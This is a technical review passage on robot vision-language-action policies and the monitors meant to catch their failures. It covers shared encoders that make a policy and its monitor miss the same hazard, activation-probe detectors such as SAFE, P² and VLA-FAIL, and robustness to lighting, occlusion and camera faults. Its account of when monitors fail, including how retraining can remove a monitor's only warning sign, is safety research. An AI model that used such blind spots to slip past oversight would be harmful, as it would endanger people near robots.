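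Larger CLIP-type encoders helped with only two of the nine patterns. On a test of matching images to captions, the So400m version of SigLIP, from which $\pi_{0.5}$'s encoder descends, got 38% of pairs right, compared with 19% for the CLIP model used to select the pairs. On the pattern closest to the kitchen case, the presence of specific features, SigLIP got 3 of 15 pairs right.

The selection rule compared one vector per picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives a vector for each patch. Two pictures can have similar overall vectors and still differ in the patches that show the dog's head. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) offers a way to check for this. For pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, it compares a model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the difference with the model's description of the picture. If the model describes the detail correctly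 but gets the question wrong, as the title suggests happens, its encoder cannot have discarded that detail.

### Newer models and repeated errors

Much newer VLMs still fail at visually simple tasks. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six of them to follow a spiral line and list the eight coloured dots on it in order. People got 98.6% of the tightest spirals right. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% on loose spirals to 20.3% on tight ones, and its most common error was jumping to a dot on the neighbouring turn. Extended reasoning raised its accuracy on tight spirals by 55.5 percentage points but used an average of 3,443 tokens per image, which would be slow for a monitor that has to stop a moving arm. Most of the other models gained little from extended reasoning.

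The researchers traced part of the problem to the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared a line on its own with the same line beside one or two others, and trained probes on the patch containing the current dot. One probe identified that dot's colour every time. Another probe's accuracy at identifying the next dot along the line fell from 57.0% with no neighbouring lines to 36.6% with two, even at the encoder's best layer. The model's tracing accuracy fell from 100% to 28%.

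The model traced every isolated line correctly while the second probe was right only 57% of the time, so the probe did not extract all the information the model had. The decline in the probe's accuracy is still evidence that nearby lines weaken the encoder's representation of what connects to what. An encoder with 411 million parameters did little better than one with 302 million. GR00T N1.7 and RoboMonitor derive from Qwen3-VL models that use the smaller size, so both could have inherited the weakness. It would matter more for a robot following a cable than for one checking for a hand.

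Hong and colleagues also ran each model three times on the same 300 spirals. When two runs of one model both failed on a spiral, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% of cases for Kimi-K3 and 74.3% for GLM-4.6V, with the other four models in between. Eight colours have 40,320 possible orders, so random guesses would almost never match.

Runs of the same model also tended to fail on the same spirals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. For two runs with equal error rates, kappa equals the correlation $\phi$ from the joint-failure formula. Part of this agreement comes from pooling loose and tight spirals, because even unrelated models fail together when some spirals are harder than others.

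These figures come from one model answering the same question repeatedly, so the language layers were identical as well as the encoder. Two different models that share an encoder could agree on a wrong answer much less often, and these figures do not estimate that rate.

### Evidence that reaches the language model but goes unused

Discarded evidence seems to account for a minority of errors in ordinary photographs. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) showed two VLMs about 6,000 images and asked for the colour, material or shape of a named object. LLaVA-1.6-7B has a CLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has one that the Qwen team trained from scratch. For each wrong answer, the researchers tested whether the model's internal vectors already supported the right one.

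The VELens probe examines the image tokens inside the language model. Suppose the question is what colour a car is, and the right answer is "yellow". At each layer, VELens applies the language model's output stage to every token in the car's region, which ranks all the words in the vocabulary. It then calculates the share of rival colour words that rank below "yellow" and averages this over the region, giving one number per layer. A logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the evidence is present. A separate probe checks that the model has located the car.

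The image tokens come before the question and can't contain information from it, so the probe isn't simply recovering the question. The combined probes separated attributes the object had from ones it lacked with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. They detected the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Because a probe can find evidence that isn't there or miss evidence that is, Veikherman and colleagues also derived lower bounds. They added noise to the object, weakening the evidence without changing the right answer. Let $m$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original image, and $m'$ the share in which it finds none after the noise. The proportion of errors with unused evidence is then at least

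$$1 - \frac{m}{m'}.$$

For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6%. An $m'$ of about 69% would give the published lower bound of 77.5%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The bounds assume that when the model has lost the visual evidence, the probe finds no evidence at least as often as it does on the noisy images. This assumption could fail if the language model guesses a likely answer, such as red for a fire engine, and the probe registers that guess as visual evidence.

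To test the diagnosis, the researchers increased the language model's attention to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. The difference supports their interpretation, but about three quarters of the first group remained wrong. The method also requires someone to mark the object's location in advance, so it can't be used for a hand that nobody has noticed.

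VELens looks for genuine evidence in the language model, so it doesn't test the encoder in isolation. If it finds that evidence, the encoder must have passed it on. If it doesn't, the evidence may have been lost in the encoder, in the network connecting it to the language model, or in the language layers. The encoder could therefore have caused fewer errors than the 15.6% and 30.0% that remain.

Neither percentage carries over to hazards. Every question in the paper named an object that was in the picture, and the results aren't broken down by object size. The monitor's question about the space under the pan doesn't name a hand, and answering it requires detecting whether something is there and where it is relative to the pan. Veikherman and colleagues expect their method to extend readily to questions about presence, but say spatial relations would need more substantial changes. An encoder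 is also more likely to discard evidence of a small, dim or partly hidden hand than of a clearly visible car's colour, so discarded evidence could account for a much larger share of errors on hazards.

The result is compatible with the existence of CLIP-blind pairs because the two studies sampled different images. Tong and colleagues searched for images that CLIP confuses, while Veikherman and colleagues used photographs of everyday objects. An encoder can have blind spots that cause few of its errors in ordinary use.

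### How fine-tuning changes a shared encoder

Once developers fine-tune either copy of a shared encoder, the policy and monitor no longer have the same $f$. The camera frame still contains the hand, so fine-tuning can restore a distinction that the original weights discarded. But training data with no hands near hot pans doesn't specifically reward restoring it. The two encoders could therefore differ in most respects and still fail on the same scenes.

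Researchers often measure drift with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). They pass the same inputs through two versions of a model and subtract the average vector from each version's results. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ in one version, which measures how similar they are, and $L_{ij}$ the same quantity in the other. CKA compares these two tables of similarities:

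$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means the inputs have the same pattern of similarities in both versions, even if the individual numbers differ. Lower values mean training has reorganised the representation.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ at three stages: the original VLM, the general robot policy, and the policy after fine-tuning on particular tasks. In OpenVLA, training mainly reorganised the visual representations and those that combine image and text. The text representations changed most in $\pi_{0.5}$. This suggests that a monitor built on PaliGemma could still represent images much as $\pi_{0.5}$ does, but the study did not compare any policy with a monitor.

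The measurements also average image tokens over many layers, so they don't isolate drift in the encoder. Shi and colleagues caution that CKA values depend on the dataset and averaging method, and that CKA does not measure perception. A shaded hand in one image out of a thousand would barely affect the result. Neither a high nor a low CKA value can therefore establish whether two models share a particular blind spot.

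*Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026) measures how far an encoder's output, before the connection to the language model, drifts from that of the pretrained version. It studies VLMs with several encoders rather than robot policies. Correct answers were associated with less drift for some encoders and more drift for others, so drift can indicate useful adaptation as well as damage.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) found that straightforward fine-tuning on robot actions degrades the visual representations that a policy inherits from its VLM. Keeping them aligned during training reduced the damage and improved performance in unfamiliar conditions. If the monitor descends from the same VLM, alignment should help the policy make fewer mistakes but may make the remaining ones more like the monitor's. Damage that affects only the policy would cause more errors overall, but the monitor might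 catch many of them. Adversarial patches that transfer from an ancestor VLM to its descendants are further evidence that some inherited representation survives.

### Policies that locate an object but reach elsewhere

A policy can also fail even when its internal vectors contain roughly the right information. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on an intermediate layer of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, to estimate the 3D positions of the objects in a task. They ran 300 simulated episodes with changed object layouts and compared the probe's estimate with the point where the gripper first closed.

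In successful episodes, the probe was off by 3.4 cm on average and the gripper by 7.8 cm. In failed episodes, the gripper closed 34.9 cm from the object, while the probe was off by 10.4 cm according to the paper's table and 12.4 cm according to its text. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to a "memory trap", in which the policy repeats a motion it learned for the original layout.

They conclude that the fault lies entirely in the action head, the part of the policy that turns vectors into motion. Their numbers support the weaker claim that the policy had better information about the object's position than its motion reflected. That information had also deteriorated. The probe's error was about three times as large in the failed episodes, and a gripper that closed 10 cm from a cup would usually miss it.

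When a policy fails after a change of camera viewpoint, the main problem may be the visual representation. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) reports that small corrections to the visual features restore the policy's performance. Scaling and shifting the encoder's output by fixed amounts can't add evidence about the scene. If that correction is enough, the output already contained the evidence, but in a form that the later layers processed incorrectly. Changing the encoder's own weights could also recover evidence that the encoder had been discarding.

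Other experiments found policies reverting to familiar behaviour. In a fruit-picking task in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), researchers changed the instruction to name a different fruit in the scene, but the policy reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses probes to test whether the newly named target is still identifiable inside $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 after such a change.

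These policies use the camera rather than simply replaying motions. When Shi and colleagues blocked $\pi_{0.5}$'s access to the image while it generated actions, its success rate fell to between 0% and 4% on four sets of simulated tasks. Hiding the target object behind a patch of background also severely reduced success. A learned motion can depend heavily on visual cues and still fail to adjust when an object moves.

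All of these experiments concern objects that the robot has to handle. Training rewards a policy for representing those objects, but does little to reward it for representing a hand that never appeared in its demonstrations. The results therefore don't show that policies usually represent the hazards they fail to avoid. If a policy represents the hand and lowers the pan anyway, a monitor with the same encoder still has the evidence it needs to raise an alarm, and a detector that reads the policy's activations might too.

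### When the shared encoder causes a coincident miss

A shared encoder is enough to make both the robot's model and the monitor miss a hand on a counter if both run the same frozen weights on the same frame, the encoder produces indistinguishable vectors for the counter with and without the hand, and the monitor treats those vectors as clear space. A larger language model or a better-worded question would not help the monitor tell the two scenes apart. The monitor could stop the robot for the hand only by also treating every similar bare counter as unsafe.

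More often, the encoder probably contributes to the miss without guaranteeing it. When Veikherman and colleagues raised the noise on an object from 0% to 90%, LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. Over the same range, the share of its original errors in which the probe found evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. Faint evidence of a hand could likewise make both models more likely to fail, while leaving the monitor some chance of detecting the hand. A common ancestor may contribute in the same way if fine-tuning leaves part of the blind spot.

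The shared encoder is irrelevant if the pan completely hides the hand from the camera, or if both encoders represent the hand clearly but the policy repeats a learned motion and the monitor misinterprets the question. Replacing the monitor's encoder while changing the rest of the monitor as little as possible can help distinguish these cases. If the miss persists with an encoder that clearly represents the hand, the miss did not require the original encoder.

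Even if discarded evidence causes only a minority of the policy's errors, it can cause most of the coincident misses. Let $w$ be the share of the policy's errors caused by discarded evidence, $m_1$ the monitor's miss rate for those errors, and $m_2$ its miss rate for the rest. The conditional miss rate is

$$w\,m_1 + (1-w)\,m_2.$$

Suppose that $w$ is 16%, close to LLaVA's share of errors without detected evidence, and that the monitor misses 90% of those errors but only 10% of the others. The monitor would then miss about 23% of the policy's errors overall, and discarded evidence would account for 63% of those misses. If a different encoder reduced $m_1$ to 30%, the conditional miss rate would fall to about 13%. The two miss rates are invented, and measuring them for a real robot would require recording both models' errors on the same hazards.

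## Can a monitor that reads the policy's own activations catch its mistakes?

In published tests, monitors that read the policy's activations often detect its failures about as well as separate VLMs do, and they respond much sooner. But they have no encoder of their own, so they can't recover information about a hand that the policy's encoder has discarded. That limitation seems a good reason to use a separate model.

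### The case for reading activations

Suppose the pan starts to slip in the kitchen robot's gripper. The policy may keep producing a smooth, plausible motion because its training data contains no slipping pans. But its activations may differ from those in successful trials, and a monitor could detect that difference before the motion goes visibly wrong.

*SAFE* offers some evidence of this from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. It measures detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On tasks outside the detectors' training data, the probabilities that OpenVLA assigned to its own action tokens gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. Sampling ten actions at each step and measuring how much they varied gave 0.65 at best. The SAFE detector, which reads the activations, reached 0.73.

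On new tasks, the best methods that sampled several actions from $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST slightly outperformed SAFE, which reads the policy's activations. But drawing ten samples made $\pi_0$ about 1.5 times slower and $\pi_0$-FAST 2.2 times slower. SAFE added less than a millisecond, because the policy computes the activations anyway.

### How activations become an alarm

SAFE is a classifier that learns from both successful and failed trials. If $e_\tau$ is the policy's final-layer vector at step $\tau$, the simpler version of the detector computes

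$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $g$ is a two-layer network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes this running total up in failed trials and down in successful ones. The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of past successes to set a limit that a new success should rarely exceed. This caps the false-alarm rate only if new trials resemble the old ones. On unseen tasks, false alarms exceeded the intended rate in three of SAFE's five benchmarks.

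SAFE's training labels are also crude. If a robot carries a carrot correctly for most of a trial and then drops it, SAFE labels every step as failing. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, argue that this mislabels many normal actions. They instead train their detector to give failed trials a higher peak score than successful ones, and to keep scores lower before their sharpest rise than after it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on failures and successes, was up to 11.7% higher than that of the strongest earlier classifier. They also report that it was 13.1% more accurate than a VLM monitor and over 2,000 times faster.

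Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, avoid failure labels altogether. They train a linear probe on $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations to estimate how much of a task remains. At step $t$ of a successful demonstration that lasts $T$ steps, the correct answer is $1 - t/T$. While the robot works, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the amount that should remain if this trial takes the average successful time $\mu_T$:

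$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

If successful trials take 100 steps on average, about 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate that 70% remains gives a score of 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

A third approach looks for activations that are unusual compared with the demonstrations. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, pass the policy's fine-tuning data through the finished policy and record the last-layer vector for each action in the planned sequence. For the action at position $s$, these vectors have a mean $\mu_s$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$, which describes how they normally vary. The novelty score of a new vector $h_s$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance

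$$(h_s - \mu_s)^\top \Sigma_s^{-1} (h_s - \mu_s).$$

Dividing by the covariance gives heavy weight to small changes in directions that hardly vary in the demonstrations. The monitor takes the largest distance over all positions. Policies such as $\pi_{0.5}$ start each motion from random numbers, which would also affect the activations, so the monitor uses the same random numbers every time.

VLA-FAIL combines this score with one computed from the actions. A policy usually plans more actions than it executes before replanning, so consecutive plans overlap. The second score measures how much the overlapping parts differ, and the alarm sounds if either score exceeds its threshold. On $\pi_{0.5}$, computing both scores increased the time per plan from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

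In tests on real robots, the novelty score tended to do better when the policy kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on a default motion that didn't fit the scene. Disagreement between plans worked better when the robot moved jerkily. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the action score ranked failures better than the novelty score on four of six tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. Activations can therefore reveal failures that the actions don't, but for this policy the actions were usually more informative.

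### Comparison with separate monitors

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues compared $P^2$ with Robometer, a separate four-billion-parameter VLM that estimates task progress from images. They ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on six simulated tasks and tested the monitors on 600 trials, half of them failures. They also tested SAFE and a novelty detector that used image features from DINO, an encoder separate from the policy's.

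| Monitor | What it reads | Failures in its training data | Time per decision | AUROC, whole trials | AUROC, single steps | Failed trials caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P^2$ | Policy's activations | No | 0.026 ms | 0.909 | 0.788 | 64% |
| SAFE, simpler version | Policy's activations | Yes | 0.12 ms | 0.930 | 0.894 | 77% |
| Robometer, as released | Camera images | Yes, from other robot data | 550 ms | 0.779 | 0.666 | 33% |
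| Robometer, fine-tuned | Camera images | Yes, including these tasks | 550 ms | 0.922 | 0.830 | 72% |
| DINO novelty detector | Camera images | No | 7.3 ms | 0.881 | 0.857 | Not reported |

The difference in speed matters because an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 14 centimetres while Robometer produced one output. The time for $P^2$ covers only the probe and excludes the policy's own computation, which would have to run with or without a monitor.

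The last column is close to what the joint-failure formula requires, because it covers only trials in which the policy failed. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives a conditional miss rate for task failures: 36% for $P^2$, 67% for Robometer as released and 28% after fine-tuning. A separate VLM therefore didn't guarantee a lower miss rate, but training it on failures from these tasks more than halved its miss rate. These figures don't measure how often a monitor misses hazards, because a dropped object counts as a failure whether or not the policy misperceived anything, and no trial put a person's hand in danger.

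The $P^2$ probe needs very little time to compute a score, but that doesn't guarantee an early warning. At the same false-alarm rate, $P^2$ had caught 19% of the failed trials by their halfway point, and the fine-tuned Robometer had caught 34%. When $P^2$ did catch a failure, it did so 60% of the way through the trial on average, compared with 56% for the fine-tuned Robometer. The robot may have to fall well behind schedule before the probe's score crosses the threshold.

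On its training tasks, the DINO detector identified individual failing steps better than $P^2$ did. On new tasks, its single-step AUROC fell to 0.656, while $P^2$ scored 0.794. A detector with its own encoder can thus work well in familiar scenes and still mistake a harmless new task for a failure.

Robot training seems to have made $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations more useful for detecting failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the VLM from which $\pi_{0.5}$ was built. The PaliGemma probe distinguished failed from successful trials with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on $\pi_{0.5}$ in the same experiment. They suggest that a policy learns to represent signs of its own impending failure as it learns to predict actions. A monitor built on the unmodified PaliGemma would lack this added information but would still share the perception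 that $\pi_{0.5}$ inherited.

Evidence from real robots is weaker and doesn't establish a ranking of the methods. The $P^2$ study had only ten successful and ten failed trials for each of six tasks, and its published averages differ from the unweighted averages of the six task values in the same table. The published average AUROC for single steps is 0.78 for $P^2$, 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer, 0.70 for Robometer as released and 0.69 for a novelty detector on the policy's activations. The unweighted averages are 0.72, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.76, respectively, which moves the novelty detector from last to first.

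$P^2$ did particularly badly when the robot poured coffee beans into a bowl. Its AUROC was 0.26, so it usually scored failing steps as healthier than successful ones. Spilled beans occupy a small part of the image, and Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues suspect that the activations didn't change enough to reveal them. If so, the probe might also miss a small or shaded hand. But the explanation is uncertain, because the AUROC on this task was 0.84 when they trained the probe without data from it.

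SAFE's real-robot tests were larger, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. The results were also modest, with no detector exceeding an AUROC of 0.64 on tasks outside its training data. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of real tasks, whose failures had less in common than those in simulation. Activations from successful and failed trials formed visibly separate groups in the simulations but not on the real arm.

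### OpenVLA with part of the image covered

Mahato and Ren tested whether OpenVLA's activations contain warning signs when the camera image deteriorates. They ran five LIBERO-10 tasks 20 times each under every condition, for 100 trials per condition. In one condition, a black rectangle covered part of every image. They left the simulated scene, instruction and success criterion unchanged. OpenVLA completed 57 of the 100 trials with a clear image and 17 with the rectangle.

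At each step, they recorded an activation vector from one layer of OpenVLA's language model without altering the policy. They then trained a logistic-regression probe to identify steps shortly before a failure. They used simple rules to set the failure time as the first moment when the robot picked up the wrong object, dropped an object or stopped making progress, or as the end of the trial if none of these happened.

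Of the three layers tested, layer 16 gave the best results. In failed trials with the rectangle, its probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method, which measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied under small random changes to the image, scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

The probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 when it was applied, without retraining, to trials with camera jitter, which shifted the image and filled the exposed edge with black. OpenVLA completed all 100 trials in which the image's colours were changed, so there were no failures to detect.

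The probe's score of 0.972 doesn't show that it could predict failures in new trials. The training and evaluation runs used the same five tasks, stored starting positions (resets) and random seed, and the image changes were a fixed function of the seed, task, trial number and step. Trial 12 of a task in the evaluation run could therefore closely replay trial 12 in the training run. A probe could score well by recognising the trial and reproducing when the earlier copy failed. Holding out whole trials would not solve this if the training run contained near copies of them. A fair test needs new starting positions or seeds.

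A probe could also succeed by detecting how late it is in the trial. When a failed trial runs out of time, the steps labelled as preceding failure are always the last ones. SAFE addresses a similar problem in LIBERO, which ends a successful trial as soon as the robot finishes but lets a failed one continue to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps could separate successes from failures perfectly, so SAFE scores all trials of a task at the length of the shortest one.

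The camera-jitter result shows that Mahato and Ren's probe wasn't responding only to the black rectangle. They acknowledge that it may still have detected poor image quality in general or progress through the task. The jitter trials also used the same tasks, starting positions and seed, so even the 0.689 result doesn't estimate how well the probe would work on unfamiliar episodes.

To turn the scores into warnings, Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores in trials with a clear image. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps. The layer-16 probe still averaged 3.32 warnings per clear-image trial. Warnings were active for 2.63% of the steps, which implies about 380 steps per trial. At OpenVLA's speed of roughly six steps a second, that would be about one warning every 19 seconds. Some of these warnings may have been justified,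 since OpenVLA failed 43 of its 100 clear-image trials. Mahato and Ren counted warnings on the same trials they used to set the threshold, so the false-alarm rate could differ on new trials.

They also tested replacing the policy's action with a dummy action during each warning. With the rectangle in place, this led to about ten warnings per trial. The lead time before failure was 182 steps, although the probe had learned to detect only the last 20. Its AUROC fell to 0.815, possibly because the probe relied partly on recognising familiar trials and the dummy actions sent the robot along new paths.

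When a warning ended the trial instead, the average was 0.91 warnings per trial, so the monitor stopped about 91% of trials early. Only 83% had failed without intervention, so some of the stopped trials would probably have succeeded.

### When the scene is misread

If the kitchen robot's encoder discards the information about the hand, SAFE, $P^2$ and VLA-FAIL's novelty score can't use the image to tell the occupied counter from an empty one, and neither can a separate monitor with the same encoder. Many policies also receive the positions of the robot's joints. If the pan touched the hand and the arm stalled, those positions would change and might trigger an alarm, but only after the pan had burned the person.

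The monitor may still raise an alarm because the scene is unusual. If all the demonstrations took place on brightly lit counters, the vectors for a shaded counter could be far from the average. VLA-FAIL's novelty score might then exceed its threshold, and the robot would stop before it reached the hand. But the shadow would have triggered the alarm, so the monitor would also stop the robot above an empty shaded counter.

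An operator might try to reduce those false alarms by adding demonstrations on shaded, empty counters. Shade would then count as normal, and the novelty score would fall. If the encoder still produced the same vectors for the shaded hand as for the bare counter, the misperception would remain without its only warning sign.

A misreading can also look normal from the start. Suppose the encoder represents a hand in an oven glove as one of the folded cloths in the demonstrations. The policy then lowers the pan smoothly, its successive plans agree and the task stays on schedule. This behavior might not trigger either $P^2$ or VLA-FAIL. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss failures in which both the activations and the actions are consistent, and they warn against relying on it alone around people. They suggest adding a VLM-based monitor that can detect failures from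 the meaning of the scene.

If the policy's activations represent the hand, a probe could in principle detect it, but these monitors aren't trained to do so. SAFE learns to predict whether the robot will complete its task, $P^2$ learns to predict how much of the task remains, and VLA-FAIL learns which activations are typical. To detect hands, someone would have to collect images with and without hands in dangerous places and train a separate probe on the resulting activations.

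Robot training may make such a probe less effective. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, trained linear probes to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. For instructions that only implied harm, the AUROC fell by 0.20 from PaliGemma to $\pi_{0.5}$ and by 0.27 from Prismatic-7B to OpenVLA-OFT. They tested the wording of instructions, not vision, so the figures don't show how well a policy represents hands. They also caution that the information may survive in a form that a linear probe can't extract, or in layers they didn't search.

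Splitting the activations into named features can help explain a failure. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. They name a feature, for example "gripper near the bowl", only if it is active almost exclusively when that description is true, and then check the name on other trials. For $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, an alarm based on the named features reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one based on the full activations, and raised half as many false alarms. They also ran the monitor on a physical robot.

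The features' names can help separate misperception from misjudgement. If the gripper closes short of a bowl while the "near the bowl" feature is inactive, the policy represented the distance correctly and closed too early. If the feature is active, that would suggest the policy misperceived the bowl's position. To test whether the policy uses these features, Ahmed and colleagues forced individual features to stay active in OpenVLA. For twelve of fourteen motion features, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

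The researchers choose the possible feature names in advance, so a hand can appear in an explanation only if hands are on the list and a feature reliably corresponds to them. If the kitchen robot's encoder discarded the information about a person's hand, the monitor might report that the policy was about to lower the pan onto a clear counter. That report would accurately describe what the policy represented but still miss the hand.

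## What do lighting changes and occlusion do to the policy and the monitor?

Poor lighting or a blocked view can remove the evidence of the hand from the kitchen robot's camera image. In that case, giving the monitor a separate encoder can't help. If the evidence remains but in a form that the policy's encoder handles badly, a different encoder may handle it well, and the monitor could then detect a hand that the policy misses.

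### Loss at the camera and loss in the encoder

Let $c$ be the process by which the camera turns a scene into an image. Write $s_h$ for the kitchen with the hand on the counter and $s_e$ for the same kitchen without it. If the pan completely hides the hand, then

$$c(s_h) = c(s_e),$$

and every model that reads only this image has to give the same output for both scenes, whatever its encoder.

Glare can hide a hand on a counter by pushing the pixels of both to the maximum value, which is 255 in an ordinary eight-bit image. A broken connection can deliver black frames or keep repeating a frame from before the hand arrived.

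If ordinary shade instead halves the brightness of every pixel, the hand and the counter still differ in the image, and doubling the values would nearly restore the original. An encoder that produces the same vectors for the hand and the counter has lost information that was in the image, and another encoder might keep it.

Darkness can either obscure a hand or erase it from the image, depending on how deep it is. Suppose the hand's pixel values average 3, the counter's average 2, and random sensor noise has a standard deviation of 4. No single pixel reveals the hand. But if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over the 1,176 pixels of a 42-by-28-pixel hand reduces it by a factor of about 34, to 0.12, which makes the difference of 1 clear. A monitor could therefore in principle find a hand in an image that looks black to a person. In still deeper darkness, both averages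 fall to zero and the image contains no information about the hand.

### Policies in changed light

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the intensity, direction and colour of the light, and the shadows, in LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,142 lighting variants among the 10,030 in *LIBERO-Plus*. Under these lighting changes, OpenVLA's task success fell from 76.5% to 4.4%. OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, fell only from 97.1% to 85.8%. Without the wrist camera, a version of OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95.3% to 68.2%, so the camera explains only part of the model's resilience.

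Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. Success was close to zero when every camera was black, but three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when only the third-person camera was black. They conclude that the close-up wrist view stays fairly stable when the light changes. That may hold less well in a real kitchen. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) corrupts both views in its tests, on the grounds that a change in lighting reaches every camera.

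Newer policies typically don't collapse under lighting changes as OpenVLA did, though these changes can still lower their success rates. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 98.3% of LIBERO-Plus's lighting variants. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 86.8%, down from 98.2% in the original setting.

Blur seems to be worse than dimness for $\pi_{0.5}$. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. $\pi_{0.5}$ kept 76.8% of its normal success rate under either brightness changes or added shadows, but only about 34% under either motion blur or defocus. At the strongest motion blur, it kept 0.5%. Dimness and blur often occur together because a camera in dim light may lengthen its exposure, which smears anything that moves.

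### Policies with a blocked view

Occlusion was the most damaging of the 22 disturbances. On average, the seven policies kept 32.7% of their normal success rate, and none kept more than 44.2%.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) appears to show the opposite. It tests three VLAs and three world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change, in about 196,000 simulated episodes. When the researchers masked the object the robot had to pick up, the models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of episodes. Masking the gripper and the points of contact lowered success much more, to between 16% and 72%. Chen and colleagues applied their occlusion to the camera image as a whole rather than to a chosen object, so it may have covered the gripper as well, which would reconcile the two findings.

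Success with the object masked is not necessarily a good sign. *LIBERO-VPro* suggests that the policies rely on where objects usually are. In its tests, no model succeeded in more than about 22% of episodes when the target was moved and a different object was put in its usual place. A policy that relies on usual positions doesn't stop when its view of the target location is blocked. In the kitchen, it might lower the pan to the usual spot on the counter even with that spot completely hidden, and a benchmark of task success would count this as a success.

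Losing a whole camera was among the worst conditions. Success fell to between 10% and 29% with one view missing, and to between 17% and 35% with one view out of date. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 43% of episodes with only its wrist camera and in 2% with only the third-person camera. On a real arm, it completed all ten pick-and-place trials with normal images, two of ten when the third-person view was delayed by one planning cycle, and none when that view was black. The same delay did no harm in a shorter task, moving a box sideways.

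### A black frame and a frozen frame

Two camera faults can produce similar success rates but very different accidents. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 with one camera's feed at a time replaced by either a black image or a repeated old one. Across 450 pooled simulated episodes per condition, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 28.9% and GR00T in 51.6% when the third-person camera was black. When that camera was frozen, both succeeded in less than 10%.

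They then measured what the robot did to its surroundings. When the wrist camera failed at the start of an episode, $\pi_{0.5}$ moved a bystander object by more than 2 cm in 5.3% of episodes with a black image and in 42.7% with a frozen one. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps in none of the blackout episodes and in 36% of the frozen ones. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with the wrist camera black and 82% with it frozen. Suh and colleagues found that a black image tends to suppress movement, which may explain the difference.

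Blackout may be a worse fault than a frozen image once the robot is holding something. When the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, $\pi_{0.5}$ dropped the object in 4% of episodes and GR00T in 6.7%, compared with 2% and 4% when the image froze. The differences are only three or four drops in 150 episodes, too few to be sure of the order. Versions of the policies trained without *proprioception*, the robot's own reading of its gripper's position and state, dropped the object far more often, in 28.7% and 42.7% of blackout episodes. The released $\pi_{0.5}$ checkpoint for LIBERO doesn't use proprioception.

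Suh and colleagues repeated part of this on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. With the third-person camera black, $\pi_{0.5}$ put a block in a bowl nine times, but in two of those trials the arm also touched something it shouldn't have. Without proprioception, $\pi_{0.5}$ never succeeded.

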